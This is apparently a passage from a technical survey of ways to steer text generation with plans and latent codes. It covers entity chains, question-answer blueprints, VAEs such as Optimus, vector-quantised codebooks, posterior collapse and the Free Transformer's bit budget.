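The decoder closely follows a suitable chain. In tests on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, the researchers gave the decoder the chain from each human-written summary, and the entities in its output matched those in that summary with a score of 98.6 out of 100.

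Planning by itself did not reduce unsupported statements. Only about 30% of XSum's training summaries use only entities found in the article, so the model learned to plan names from elsewhere. Deleting these names from the plan helped, at least by an automatic count of how many entities in the output also occurred in the article. That share rose from 75% to 94% for articles whose human-written summaries used only entities from the article, and from 36% to 75% for the rest. Every entity left in the edited plans came from the article, so the unsupported entities that remained must have entered while the decoder was writing the summary. The researchers acknowledge that nothing strictly binds the summary to the plan.

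Human ratings of faithfulness improved less. On a five-point scale, with 50 articles from each group, deletion lowered the average from 4.13 to 4.09 in the easier group and raised it from 3.31 to 3.53 in the harder one. The best result in the harder group, 3.85, came from combining deletion with training data from which the researchers had removed every summary that mentioned an entity missing from its article.

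### Questions and answers as plans

*Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) replaced the names with question-and-answer pairs. A plan for a text about a car might include "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" with the answer "Ford". This pair records who built the car and when in ordinary language, so a user can edit it without learning a notation.

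Software generated the training plans. One model wrote questions about the names and noun phrases in each human-written summary. A consistency check then discarded any question-answer pair whose question led to a different answer. Further filters kept at most one pair for each claim. For the Mustang text, these steps cut 18 pairs to four. One discarded pair gave 1970 as the last year Shelby American built the car, but the text gave 1968.

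A blueprint can be longer than the text it plans, which is a problem for a decoder with limited output length, so the researchers also built a version that plans one sentence, writes it, and then plans the next.

Users can edit these plans as they edit entity chains. In an answer about bulldogs, the plan included a question about which breed existed but was "no longer extinct", and the text repeated the error. A user changed the phrase to "now extinct" and added a question-answer pair about what the dogs were bred for, and the new text reflected both changes. Cutting most of a plan about Hinduism reduced the text to one sentence. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) provides a web application for such edits, where users control the length of a summary by changing the number of pairs.

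The 2022 team measured unsupported statements with a classifier that predicts whether the source supports each sentence. The table gives the percentage of supported sentences for three kinds of text.

| Method | Answers from web pages | Wikipedia introductions | TV episode summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| Plan for each sentence | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |
| Same, without pairs the source can't answer | 85.5 | 66.6 | 24.1 |
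| Same, with one pair per sentence and no check | 85.7 | 65.4 | 24.8 |

Planning sentence by sentence helped most on the hardest material, and removing unsupported pairs helped a little more. But limiting each sentence to one pair did about as well without any check against the source, so some of the benefit of editing may come from simpler sentences, which leave less room for error. The figures for television are low partly because the classifier processed long transcripts in pieces, so it would reject a true sentence whose evidence was spread over several scenes.

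Despite these gains, texts written from the edited plans overlapped less with the human-written summaries than texts written without a plan, on all three kinds of material. A version that planned only the answers, without their questions, scored 52.1% on the Wikipedia introductions, below the model with no plan.

Annotators also compared the plans with the texts. In the sentence-by-sentence version, between 3% and 12% of the pairs were missing from the text, depending on the material, and the text contradicted almost 3%. When the model planned an entire television summary before writing it, 27% of the pairs were missing. Some of these omissions are noise from the question generator, since 2% to 5% of pairs were missing even when the software had extracted the plan from a human-written summary. The texts also contained some information that wasn't in their plans. Readable plans can still be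 tedious, since annotators judged 82% of the sentence-by-sentence version's pairs redundant for television episodes.

*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) extends blueprints to text that cites its sources. It compares a model that writes the questions in its plan with one that copies them from its input, which includes many software-generated questions for each passage. Copying should make the plan less likely to include questions on topics the sources don't cover, though the decoder could still stray from the plan.

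### Labels for steps of reasoning

The Manchester thesis *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* uses AMR graphs to define ten types of inference. The model receives the name of the type as its code, not the graph itself. In argument substitution, for example, "milk is a kind of liquid" and "liquids can flow" lead to "milk can flow", because milk replaces liquids in the second graph. Other types join two premises with "and" or turn them into an if–then sentence.

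The data are 5,134 cases from EntailmentBank, a collection of elementary science explanations. Each case has two premises and a conclusion. Two annotators assigned a type to 84% of the cases. The rest needed outside knowledge or did not match any consistent operation on the graphs.

The thesis then compares where to put the label in T5, an encoder–decoder model. BLEU scores, here from 0 to 1, measure how closely the output matches the correct conclusion.

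| Model | No label | After the conclusion | Before the conclusion, in the decoder | Before the premises, in the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 small | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| T5 base | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| T5 large | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The encoder was the best place for the inference-type label at every model size. A label after the conclusion comes too late to guide the writing, and in T5 base it did considerable harm. The gains were small in decoder-only models, for example from 0.60 to 0.63 in Llama 3.2 1B. With entity chains, by contrast, Narayan and colleagues (2021) got better summaries on XSum when they placed the human-written summary's chain in the decoder rather than the encoder. The difference makes some sense, because a chain lists words for the decoder to write, while an inference type determines how to combine the premises, which the encoder can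 do before any writing starts.

The scores overstate how much the labels help with reasoning. Annotators chose each label by comparing the premises with the correct conclusion, and the model received these labels during testing too, which gave it a hint about the form of the answer. The higher scores are good evidence that it used the hint.

A separate test of control avoids this problem by having the model draw several types of conclusion from the same premises. GPT-4o judged that 67% of the conclusions from T5 base were consistent with the premises and that 63% matched the requested type. The thesis gives no score on this test for a model without labels, and its author warns that judges like GPT-4o are unreliable on logic.

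The printed examples show how requests can go wrong. Given the premises "a pumpkin contains seeds" and "fruit contains seeds" and the label for conjunction, the model produced an acceptable conclusion, "a pumpkin and fruit both contain seeds". With the label for substituting a whole clause, it produced "fruit is a kind of pumpkin". In training, the label always fitted the premises because it came from an actual conclusion. The model therefore never saw a request for a type of inference that the premises don't allow, and it had no way to refuse one.

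### A path of vectors

Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modeling via Stochastic Processes*, built a planner called Time Control that needs no parser, annotators or list of types. Its plan is a series of vectors, one per sentence, each with 8, 16 or 32 numbers.

An encoder learns to produce the vectors from ordinary documents. Training takes three sentences from a document, in order, and pulls the middle one's vector towards the straight line between the other two. It pushes sentences from other documents away from that line. The model for the path is a Brownian bridge, a random walk with fixed ends:

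$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\left(1-\tfrac{t}{T}\right)z_0 + \tfrac{t}{T}\,z_T,\; \tfrac{t(T-t)}{T}\right).$$

Here $z_0$ and $z_T$ are the vectors at the two ends, and the last term is the variance. With $T = 10$, the variance is 0.9 one step from either end and 2.5 in the middle, which lets the path vary along the way while still ending at $z_T$.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 with the current sentence's vector added to the embedding of every token. To generate a document, the program samples a start vector, an end vector and a path between them, and moves to the next vector on the path whenever GPT-2 finishes a sentence.

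After publication, Wang and colleagues discovered that their original code had not used the path towards the goal during generation. Their corrected paper compares the path with a static plan that repeats the first vector throughout. In one test, they made models continue restaurant-booking dialogues far beyond their normal length and measured how much the length of the speakers' turns deviated from the average. With 32-number vectors, the deviation was 33% for the path, 9% for the static plan and 82% for GPT-2 without vectors. On film-ticket dialogues, it was 54%, 30% and 109%, respectively. On Wikipedia articles about cities, at normal length, GPT-2 without vectors matched the usual section lengths at least as well as both the path and the static plan. No method was consistently best at keeping sections in the right order.

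The static plan contains no information about how the text should progress, so its success can't come from following a path to a goal. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with the vectors makes the decoder more stable on long texts. This is useful, but it differs from planning with an entity chain or a blueprint, where changing one item is supposed to change a particular part of the text.

Time Control's vectors are also much harder to edit than a blueprint. A user who wants the sixth sentence of a restaurant dialogue to be about vegetarian dishes can add a question about them at that point in a blueprint. With Time Control, the user would have to write a sentence like the one they want, run it through the encoder, and use the result as the sixth vector, and its 32 numbers might not preserve the vegetarian topic.

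## Codes learned by compressing sentences

Time Control trains its encoder to place a sentence on a path through a document, which does little to make its vectors preserve a detail such as vegetarian food. An autoencoder's encoder turns a sentence into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the sentence using that code. The decoder has to guess any detail the code omits, so training rewards the encoder for keeping such details. This training needs no labels, graphs or annotators, but it doesn't determine what each part of the code means.

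### The variational autoencoder

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) does not map a sentence $x$ to a single point. For each number in the code it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the code $z$ is a random draw around the mean:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Because the noise $\varepsilon$ comes from outside the network, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ affect $z$ through ordinary arithmetic. Gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust each weight, can therefore pass from the decoder back to the encoder. The loss is

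$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for this sentence and $p(z)$ is the prior, a distribution fixed in advance, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 for each number.

The term on the left is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the original words a low probability. The term on the right, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For a single number it equals

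$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

If the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every sentence, the divergence is zero and the code carries no information. If it outputs $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ for a sentence, the code is precise and the divergence is about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits.

The two terms conflict, and the weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. At $\beta = 0$ the encoder can shrink each sentence's distribution to a single point, and the decoder never trains on the space between points. The KL term widens the distributions and draws their means towards zero, so the distributions of different sentences overlap and the decoder trains on points between their means. Too large a $\beta$ can lead to posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores $z$.

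At $\beta = 1$, $-\mathcal{L}$ is also a lower bound on the log-probability of a sentence under the whole model. The probability itself is an average over every possible $z$, which would take too much computation to evaluate. To write a new sentence, a program draws $z$ from the prior and runs the decoder on it.

### Optimus

*OPTIMUS* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020) was the first large VAE for language, built from two existing networks. The encoder is BERT, a Google model that processes a whole sentence at once, and the decoder is GPT-2. BERT puts a special token at the front of every sentence, and a learned matrix shrinks that token's final vector from 768 numbers to a 32-number $z$.

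The code $z$ enters GPT-2 through both the attention layers (a route called "memory") and the token embeddings. Fang and colleagues later used the same two routes. Memory alone worked much better than embeddings alone, and combining them worked slightly better still. Li and colleagues suspect that memory works better because it makes $z$ directly available at all 12 layers.

Optimus was trained on nearly two million Wikipedia sentences of at most 64 tokens, then fine-tuned on other collections. On sentences about everyday scenes, GPT-2 without a code had a perplexity of 19.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens to choose from at each step, so lower is better. Optimus had a perplexity of 13.5 with a setting that stored little information in $z$, and 29.6 with one that stored much more. Storing more information about a sentence in the code can therefore make the model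 worse at predicting text overall.

A user can't write the 32 numbers in $z$ by hand, so Li and colleagues also tried to produce them from a label. They fine-tuned Optimus on restaurant reviews, froze it, and trained a small generator to turn "positive" or "negative" plus random noise into a code. A classifier found the requested sentiment in 99.8% of the resulting reviews, although the paper's negative examples include the positive phrase "love the fresh staff as well!"

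### Interpolation and arithmetic

Another way to obtain a code is to combine the codes of existing sentences. Interpolation moves in a straight line from one code to another, and the decoder writes a sentence at each stop:

$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2 .$$

One of Optimus's interpolation paths starts with a sentence about children looking for clear water and ends with one about two people playing soccer. At $\tau = 0.3$ the children are looking at a large group of people, at 0.5 "the people are watching a group of ducks", and at 0.6 they are playing soccer. Each sentence is fluent, but a reader could not have predicted the ducks from the first and last sentences.

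Li and colleagues also compared paths with and without the KL term. Both began with a little girl playing with toys and ended with children watching a train. With the KL term, the sentences in between were about a playground, a show and a circus. Without it, three sentences in a row were about a playhouse, and the path had already reached its last sentence at $\tau = 0.7$.

Arithmetic applies the difference between two sentences to a third:

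$$z_D = z_B - z_A + z_C .$$

If $A$ is "a girl makes a silly face", $B$ is "two soccer players are playing soccer" and $C$ is "a girl poses for a picture", the result is "two soccer players are at a soccer game." The step from $A$ to $B$ changes both the number of people and the topic, and the result reflects both changes, so a user who wanted only the plural also gets a sports topic. The step can also erase most of $C$. For example, a sentence about a little boy eating soup becomes "two men are in baseball practice".

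Some results make no sense. In another example, applying the difference between a sentence about people walking near a road and one about a girl riding a white horse to a sentence about a small dog in water produced "a little girl is a golden retriever", in a striped swimsuit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the compact code has trouble with long or complex sentences and that paths sometimes repeat. Numbers can also jump, such as from one to five to twenty.

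### Where "animals" is in the space

If moving a code changes several things at once, it would help to know which regions of the space correspond to which parts of a sentence. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Yingji Zhang's Manchester thesis, looks in Optimus for regions that correspond to a word in a semantic role, such as "animals" as the doer. The experiments in this part of the thesis use only short explanatory sentences from school science, such as "animals require food for survival", so they don't show how the space is organised for ordinary prose.

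Zhang proposes that each pair of role and word occupies a convex cone, a region that contains every sum of its members with non-negative weights. Two sentences about animals as doers would both lie in the "animals" cone, as would their sum and every point between them, but their difference could lie outside it.

The results partly fit this picture. When Zhang added the codes of two sentences about what animals require and sampled near the result, the decoder produced "animals eat plants" and "animals produce milk". Subtracting the code of one sentence about water from that of another led to sentences about quartz and igneous rock. Addition preserved the shared word far more often than subtraction did, but for some pairs of role and word it did so less than half the time, whereas in a true cone it always would. Zhang attributes the low rates to how few sentences share each pair, and finds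 that the regions overlap considerably.

To move from one region to another, the thesis trains a decision tree to tell codes of "cause" sentences from codes of "mean" sentences, then follows a path through the tree, changing the code one number at a time. In 71 of 100 attempts, "cause" became "mean". The rest of the sentence was less stable. One path from "fire causes chemical change" reached "fire means chemical change", but it first produced a sentence about smoke harming organisms, and it later produced "waste means igneous metal".

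Zhang then tried to separate the regions with a second network, which maps the codes of Optimus, a frozen BERT–GPT-2 autoencoder, into a new space and can map them back exactly. Training moves each sentence's code towards the centre of its group, such as all sentences with "animals" as the doer. A simple classifier identified the doer 97.2% of the time from Optimus's codes and 97.9% of the time from the codes in the new space.

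The effect was easier to see in interpolation. Between "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive", Optimus produced "humans convert food into animal prey". Interpolation in the new space kept the verb "require" throughout, in sentences such as "animals require water to live".

For a numerical comparison, the thesis divides the direct distance between the two end sentences by the length of the path through the intermediate ones:

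$$\mathrm{IS} = \frac{\delta(s_0, s_T)}{\sum_t \delta(s_t, s_{t+1})} .$$

The distance $\delta$ depends on how far apart two sentences' words are in meaning, and an interpolation smoothness of 1 indicates a path with no detours. Optimus averaged 0.22 and the supervised space 0.28. The BERT–GPT-2 autoencoder without a KL term scored 0.26, above Optimus. This result fits poorly with Li and colleagues' examples and suggests that the KL term does not always make paths smoother.

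### Vectors for rules of reasoning

The thesis also tries to put a rule of inference into a vector, such as the rule that turns $8\sin u$ into $8\cos u$. The decoder is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small GPT-style model from Alibaba. For each new problem, a search program finds 12 solved problems with similar wording. An encoder compresses each one into a vector of 32 numbers, and these vectors are averaged to give $z$. Training a classifier at the same time pushes $z$ to encode which rule applies. The tasks cover mathematical derivations and syllogisms as well as the explanatory sentences.

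Adding $z$ to the attention queries generally worked better than feeding it in through the keys and values. With a moderate weight on the classifier, accuracy rose from the fine-tuned Qwen model's 38% to 66% on derivations, and from 70% to 86% on syllogisms. On explanatory sentences, the BLEU score of the conclusions fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Part of the improvement may come from the 12 solved examples, which the plain model did not have. Zhang did try giving Qwen examples as text, but it kept writing more examples after its answer, and Zhang scored this output without trimming it.

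The most revealing test used unfamiliar variables. A rule such as differentiation works the same way whatever letters the formula contains, yet accuracy was 1.85% both with the vector and without it. Zhang concludes that such decoders tend to memorise patterns of input and output. The classifier did separate the vectors into clusters by rule, and these disappeared when its weight was close to zero, but the decoder still failed to apply the rules to new symbols.

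Giving the classifier more weight did not reliably improve results either. At full weight, accuracy on syllogisms dropped to 33%, while a version without the trained prior, the part that contains the classifier, reached 92%.

### Latents instead of prompts

In 2023 a developer applied the autoencoder idea to a larger decoder and to open-ended stories. The model, BigVAE, is an adaptive VAE (AdaVAE), which adds small sets of weights to an existing language model, here Mistral 7B, to adapt it as both encoder and decoder. The encoder compresses 64 tokens into a vector of 768 numbers, called a latent. After training the autoencoder, the developer froze the encoder and retrained the decoder to write the next 64 tokens of a story from the latent and the earlier text.

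The argument for such a model starts with a weakness of prompting base models. Because these models only continue text and aren't trained to follow instructions, a user has to steer them by adding something that belongs in the text. For example, to show that a therapist in a dialogue is meeting a client for the first time, the user can have the therapist ask for the client's name, but this also fixes how the conversation opens. The user can instead place the dialogue inside another text, such as a complaint posted online, but this also constrains the dialogue, which now has to be one that somebody would post.

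A latent influences the continuation without adding text to the story. It also allows operations that have no good equivalent for prompts. The developer averaged the latents of several passages of their own writing to steer the model towards that style, then scaled the result back up because averaging shortens a vector. Mixing the latent of a paragraph's opening into later latents helped keep the paragraph on topic. To steer towards a planned ending, they encoded a passage like the one they wanted and gave its latent more weight as the story went on.

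In one example, the developer took a latent from a first-person passage about enjoying a sudden downpour and applied it to a third-person story about a girl and her dog. In one of four continuations, it rained and the girl danced. In another, she went looking for water because she liked getting wet. The other two had no rain, and one had a blinding sun. The latent could therefore carry an idea into a new setting, but not reliably. The developer said that the method does not give full control, but considered the results a lower bound because little work had gone into improving it. One user found that the vectors did not steer the text or reconstruct the original passages very well. There was no measured comparison with prompts, so the claim that the method gives greater control has less support than the claim that it gives greater freedom.

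### Choosing an entry from a codebook

All of these codes are continuous, so a small change in any number gives a slightly different code. Vector quantisation instead allows only a limited set of codes. The model learns a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors, and replaces each encoder output with the nearest entry.

Suppose the codebook has the entries $e_1 = (0,0)$, $e_2 = (1,1)$ and $e_3 = (2,0)$, and the encoder outputs $z_e = (0.8, 0.6)$. The squared distances are

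$$
\begin{aligned}
\|z_e - e_1\|^2 &= 0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1.0,\\
\|z_e - e_2\|^2 &= 0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2,\\
\|z_e - e_3\|^2 &= 1.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 1.8.
\end{aligned}
$$

Entry 2 is nearest, so the decoder receives $(1,1)$, and a log can record the code as "2". An encoder output of $(0.9, 0.7)$ also maps to entry 2, so the decoder cannot distinguish the two cases.

This makes the encoder hard to train. A tiny change in its output usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the gradient through the choice is zero and the encoder learns nothing from the decoder's errors. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), which introduced the vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), uses the straight-through estimator. This copies the gradient at the decoder's input $(1,1)$ unchanged to the encoder's output $(0.8, 0.6)$. If a larger first coordinate would have reduced the decoder's error, training increases the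 encoder's first coordinate from 0.8. The copied gradient is biased, as *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) points out, but it works in practice.

The shortcut bypasses the codebook, so the entries need a loss of their own. With $e_k$ for the chosen entry, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(x \mid e_k) + \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2 ,$$

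where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The middle term, the codebook loss, moves entry 2 towards $(0.8, 0.6)$. The last term, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards $(1,1)$. Here $\beta$ weights the commitment loss, not a KL term. According to *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023), drawing the two together also keeps the copied gradient accurate, since the copy treats them as the same point.

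*Generative Models* (2026) describes replacing the codebook loss with an update that moves each entry towards a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. If $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.2, 0.8)$ are both assigned to entry 2, the entry moves towards their mean, $(1.0, 0.7)$.

Both methods update an entry only when it is the nearest one to an encoder output. If every output is closer to $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$ than to $(2,0)$, entry 3 never moves and may never be used. The size of a codebook is therefore only an upper limit on the number of codes the model uses.

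A VQ-VAE still counts as a VAE. The encoder gives probability 1 to one entry, and the prior gives each of the $K$ entries probability $1/K$, so the KL divergence is always $\log K$. This constant does not affect the gradients, so the KL term does not push the encoder to remove information from the code.

### A codebook inside T5

T5VQVAE, another model from *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, puts a codebook of 10,000 entries between the encoder and decoder of T5. It replaces the encoder's vector for each token with the nearest entry, and the decoder receives the entries through cross-attention. A ten-token sentence becomes ten entries, each carrying up to 13.3 bits. This compresses the sentence much less than encoding it as a single vector would.

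The difference is clearest in reconstruction. In one of Zhang's tests, Optimus rebuilt "a bee is a kind of living thing" as "a frog is a kind of amphibian". It kept the sentence pattern, which is very common in the training data, but changed the content. Zhang's earlier remedy was a separate encoder for the parse tree, which raised BLEU on explanatory sentences from 0.35 to 0.65. However, a better-trained Optimus in a later chapter reached 0.68 without it.

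For each measure, the table compares the best version of Optimus with the larger T5VQVAE and with ordinary T5 of the same size, which has no codebook. Every row except the last covers only short explanatory sentences.

| Measure | Optimus | T5VQVAE | Ordinary T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a sentence (BLEU) | 0.68 | 0.82 | – |
| Interpolation smoothness | 0.22 | 0.65 | – |
| Conclusion from two premises (BLEU) | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
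| Mathematical derivation (BLEU) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The smoothness scores come from different procedures. Optimus moves a single vector in a straight line, while T5VQVAE moves separately at each token position, choosing a codebook entry near both the previous one and the target. Words shared by the start and end sentences can therefore stay in place. A smooth path can still change the meaning abruptly. When T5VQVAE interpolated between "some birds have a speckled brown color" and a sentence about mammals without wings, its first new sentence was "some birds do not have speckled brown feathers", which keeps similar wording but adds a negation.

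In the inference test, the codebook preserved far more than Optimus's single vector but less than ordinary T5. The smaller T5VQVAE scored only 0.11, so the result depends heavily on model size. Optimus was slightly ahead on mathematical derivations like those in training, but T5VQVAE did better on longer expressions and on simpler ones.

One entry per token also allows local edits. In the version trained to rebuild sentences, Zhang took the premises "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal" and replaced the code for "fish" in the second with the code for "shark". The decoder then wrote "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal". Edits were less precise in the version trained to draw conclusions. From "a human is a kind of object" and "a child is a kind of young human", the correct conclusion is "a child is a kind of object". When Zhang varied the code for "object" in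 the first premise, other words in the conclusion changed too, and one result was "a boy is a kind of young object". Zhang infers that in this version the encoder does all of the inference, before the decoder receives the codes.

### What a discrete code makes possible

A VQ-VAE with 10,000 codebook entries and ten positions has $10^{40}$ possible codes, but each position can hold only one of 10,000 entries. Someone with a log of the codes can therefore count how often entry 412 occurred and collect every sentence whose code contained it. Continuous codes almost never repeat, so counting them would require deciding how close two vectors must be to be treated as the same.

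A discrete code can also be repeated exactly, because the same list of integers gives the decoder the same vectors, with no rounding or encoder noise. If the earlier text is also the same and the program always takes the most probable token, the output should be the same too. Because the code is a sequence of integers, a second model can learn to predict it as a language model predicts words.

The loss rewards entries for helping to rebuild text, whether or not a person could describe what they stand for. In T5VQVAE, for example, the verb "is" was spread over 24 entries. The entry numbers are also arbitrary. Swapping entries 412 and 413 throughout the codebook and the log would change neither the decoder's output nor the loss.

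## Making the decoder depend on the code

A decoder that predicts each word from the words before it can rebuild much of a text without any code. Text models are therefore especially prone to posterior collapse, in which the decoder makes no use of its code (*Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model*, 2025). In the extreme case, the encoder's distribution over codes (the "posterior") converges to the prior, and the codes carry no information about the data (*λ-VAE*, 2026).

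### How much a code can save

Let $C$ be the context that the decoder already has, $Y$ the text still to come, and $F$ the code. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin has one bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. The most that the code can save is

$$I(Y;F\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid C,F).$$

This is the uncertainty about the text given the context, minus the uncertainty that remains when the decoder also has the code. It is called conditional mutual information, and it also limits how much the code can reduce the training loss. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains that a model's loss is the number of bits needed to transmit the data using the model's predictions, and that mutual information caps how many of those bits an extra input can save. The cap assumes that the decoder without the code already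 predicts as well as possible. A weaker decoder could gain more, because the code may also provide the result of a calculation that the decoder does badly.

Cukier (2026), in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models*, derives the bound

$$I(Y;F\mid C) \le \min\big[H(Y\mid C),\, H(F\mid C)\big].$$

A code can't save more bits than it takes to encode the text given the context alone, or more than the code contains beyond the context. If the context already determines the code, the code saves nothing. For example, a code for "French" doesn't help a decoder whose context is already a paragraph of French.

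Suppose half of all film reviews are favourable and the code gives the verdict, which is one bit of information. If the decoder has 2.6 bits of uncertainty per token, a 200-token review has 520 bits, and perfect use of the code lowers the loss by 0.2%. As with control codes, most of this saving comes in the opening words. In the earlier coin example, $Z$ saves 0.53 bits on the first copy but only 0.21 after 1, 1, 0. A reader would care about the verdict more than almost anything else in the review, but it accounts for only one of the 520 bits in the loss.

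The VAE's loss also charges for the information in a code. Altabaa and Lafferty split the loss into parts that show what happens. In the notation above,

$$\mathcal{L} = H(Y\mid C) - (1-\beta)\,I(Y;F\mid C) + G,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL term and $G$, which is never negative, measures how far the decoder and the prior are from the best ones for the current encoder. At $\beta = 1$, the charge for each bit cancels the saving exactly. A decoder that ignores the code can bring $G$ to zero and reach the lowest possible loss, while a decoder that uses the code can at best tie with it. Information lowers the loss only when $\beta$ is below 1, and above 1 it raises the loss.

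One remedy, KL annealing, starts training with a small $\beta$ and raises it gradually. Other remedies limit the decoder's capacity or arrange the latent variables in layers. The GP-VAE study removes the decoder's access to earlier words, so the latent variables must encode the order of the text.

Free bits, a method from Kingma and colleagues in 2016, exempts a set amount of information in the code from the KL penalty. It replaces the KL term with $\max(0, \mathrm{KL} - \kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is a chosen threshold. With $\kappa$ at half a bit, a code that carries 0.3 bits has no penalty and one that carries 0.8 bits has a penalty of 0.3, so the encoder gains nothing by shrinking a code that is already below the threshold. Optimus, the BERT–GPT-2 autoencoder, used this method. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) points out that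 in a standard VAE the latent variable is the decoder's only source of information about the input, so forcing it to stay active has to improve reconstruction. A GPT-style decoder also has the earlier text, so free bits removes a reason to abandon the code but doesn't guarantee that the decoder needs it.

### When the code copies the text

A threshold that lets the codes carry too much information can cause the opposite failure. In training, the codes come from an encoder that has read the finished text. If they have enough room, the encoder can spell out every token, and the decoder only has to transcribe them. The uncertainty $H(Y\mid C,F)$ is then zero, the mutual information is at its maximum, and the training loss is very low. At generation time there is no finished text to encode, so the code comes from another source, and the decoder has not learned to write text that the code doesn't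 spell out.

Fleuret labels the KL term "how much we cheat" in slides for a talk on his model. A useful code needs a limit on how many bits it may carry about the text. The limit must be high enough for the code to convey a decision, such as a review's verdict, but too low for it to convey the whole review.

### Inside the Free Transformer

Fleuret built the Free Transformer around such a budget. Its larger version has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and the first 16 layers process the text as usual. Each token then gets one of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ codes, which a learned linear map turns into a vector. The next layer computes its queries from the text's activations alone, and its keys and values from the activations plus the code vectors. The remaining layers need no changes.

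The encoder reuses the first 16 layers and adds one more. This extra layer can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, because a code may concern something that appears only at the end of the text. It uses the same learned query vector at every position. Fleuret chose this to discourage the encoder from mapping each token to a code, and to encourage it to capture properties of the whole sequence. Because the encoder and decoder share half the stack, the overhead in computation and memory is one layer in 32, or 3.1%. For the smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, it is 3.6%. He didn't test whether another injection depth would work better.

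For each token the encoder outputs 16 numbers, which give the probabilities of 16 separate bits. The program draws the bits, and together they pick one of the 65,536 entries. Gradients pass back through the probabilities of the entries, a relative of the straight-through estimator. The prior gives every entry the same probability, so the KL divergence for token $t$, in bits, is

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = 16 - H(q_t),$$

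where $q_t$ is the encoder's distribution over entries. An encoder with no preference about any bit has a divergence of zero. If it is certain of one bit and indifferent about the other 15, the divergence is 1. A divergence of half a bit corresponds to being 89% sure of a single bit. The training loss adds the free-bits penalty, averaged over the $T$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{KL}_t - \kappa\big).$$

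When the model reads a prompt, the encoder supplies codes that fit the prompt. For each new token, the program then draws one of the 65,536 entries uniformly at random.

Fleuret argues that independent random draws can be used to plan a text, because a large enough network can compute any decision from a random number together with the earlier text and earlier decisions. For example, the draw at the first token could determine the verdict of a whole review, and later layers could look it up from every later position. But because the network can interpret a draw differently depending on the context, an entry needn't have a fixed meaning.

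### A test with letters

To see what information the codes would carry, Fleuret trained a small model on artificial strings. Each has 64 underscores, with one capital letter written eight times in a row at a random position. Each character turns into an exclamation mark with probability 1/16, and a prompt in front names the letter. A shortened example is `R>____RRRRRRRR_____!____`.

The letter is in the prompt, so a code for it would save nothing. The code could still carry the position, which has 57 possible values or 5.8 bits, and the exclamation marks, which have about 21.6 bits in total. Fleuret trained models at four thresholds, then generated several strings from the same set of random codes. Whatever stayed the same across those strings must have come from the codes or the prompt.

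| Threshold per token | Budget for 64 tokens | Result with the codes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | 1 bit | Position still varies widely, as in a plain decoder |
| 1/8 bit | 8 bits | Position nearly constant, exclamation marks vary |
| 1 bit | 64 bits | Position and most exclamation marks nearly constant |
| 8 bits | 512 bits | Strings nearly constant but malformed |

The results match the arithmetic well. One bit is too few to encode the position, and eight bits can encode the position but not the exclamation marks. At 8 bits per token, the encoder had room to copy the string, and the printed samples show the letter in scattered fragments instead of a run of eight. One sample has an F in a string that should have contained only the letter O.

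The samples show signs of trouble at 1 bit too. The five strings that Fleuret printed with independent codes average about nine exclamation marks, compared with four in the training data. A likely cause is that the random codes used at generation are distributed differently from the encoder's codes in training.

### The budget on real text

On real text, Fleuret tried thresholds of 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4 bits per token. With 4 bits, both the training loss and benchmark performance collapsed, a sign that the encoder was passing the tokens through the code. The ordinary 8B model has a loss of about 1.8 nats per token, or $1.8 / \ln 2 \approx 2.6$ bits, so a 4-bit code has more than enough room for all the information the decoder lacks about each token. A 2-bit code is too small for that, and a half-bit code can account for at most $0.5 / 2.6$, or about 19%, of the ordinary model's uncertainty.

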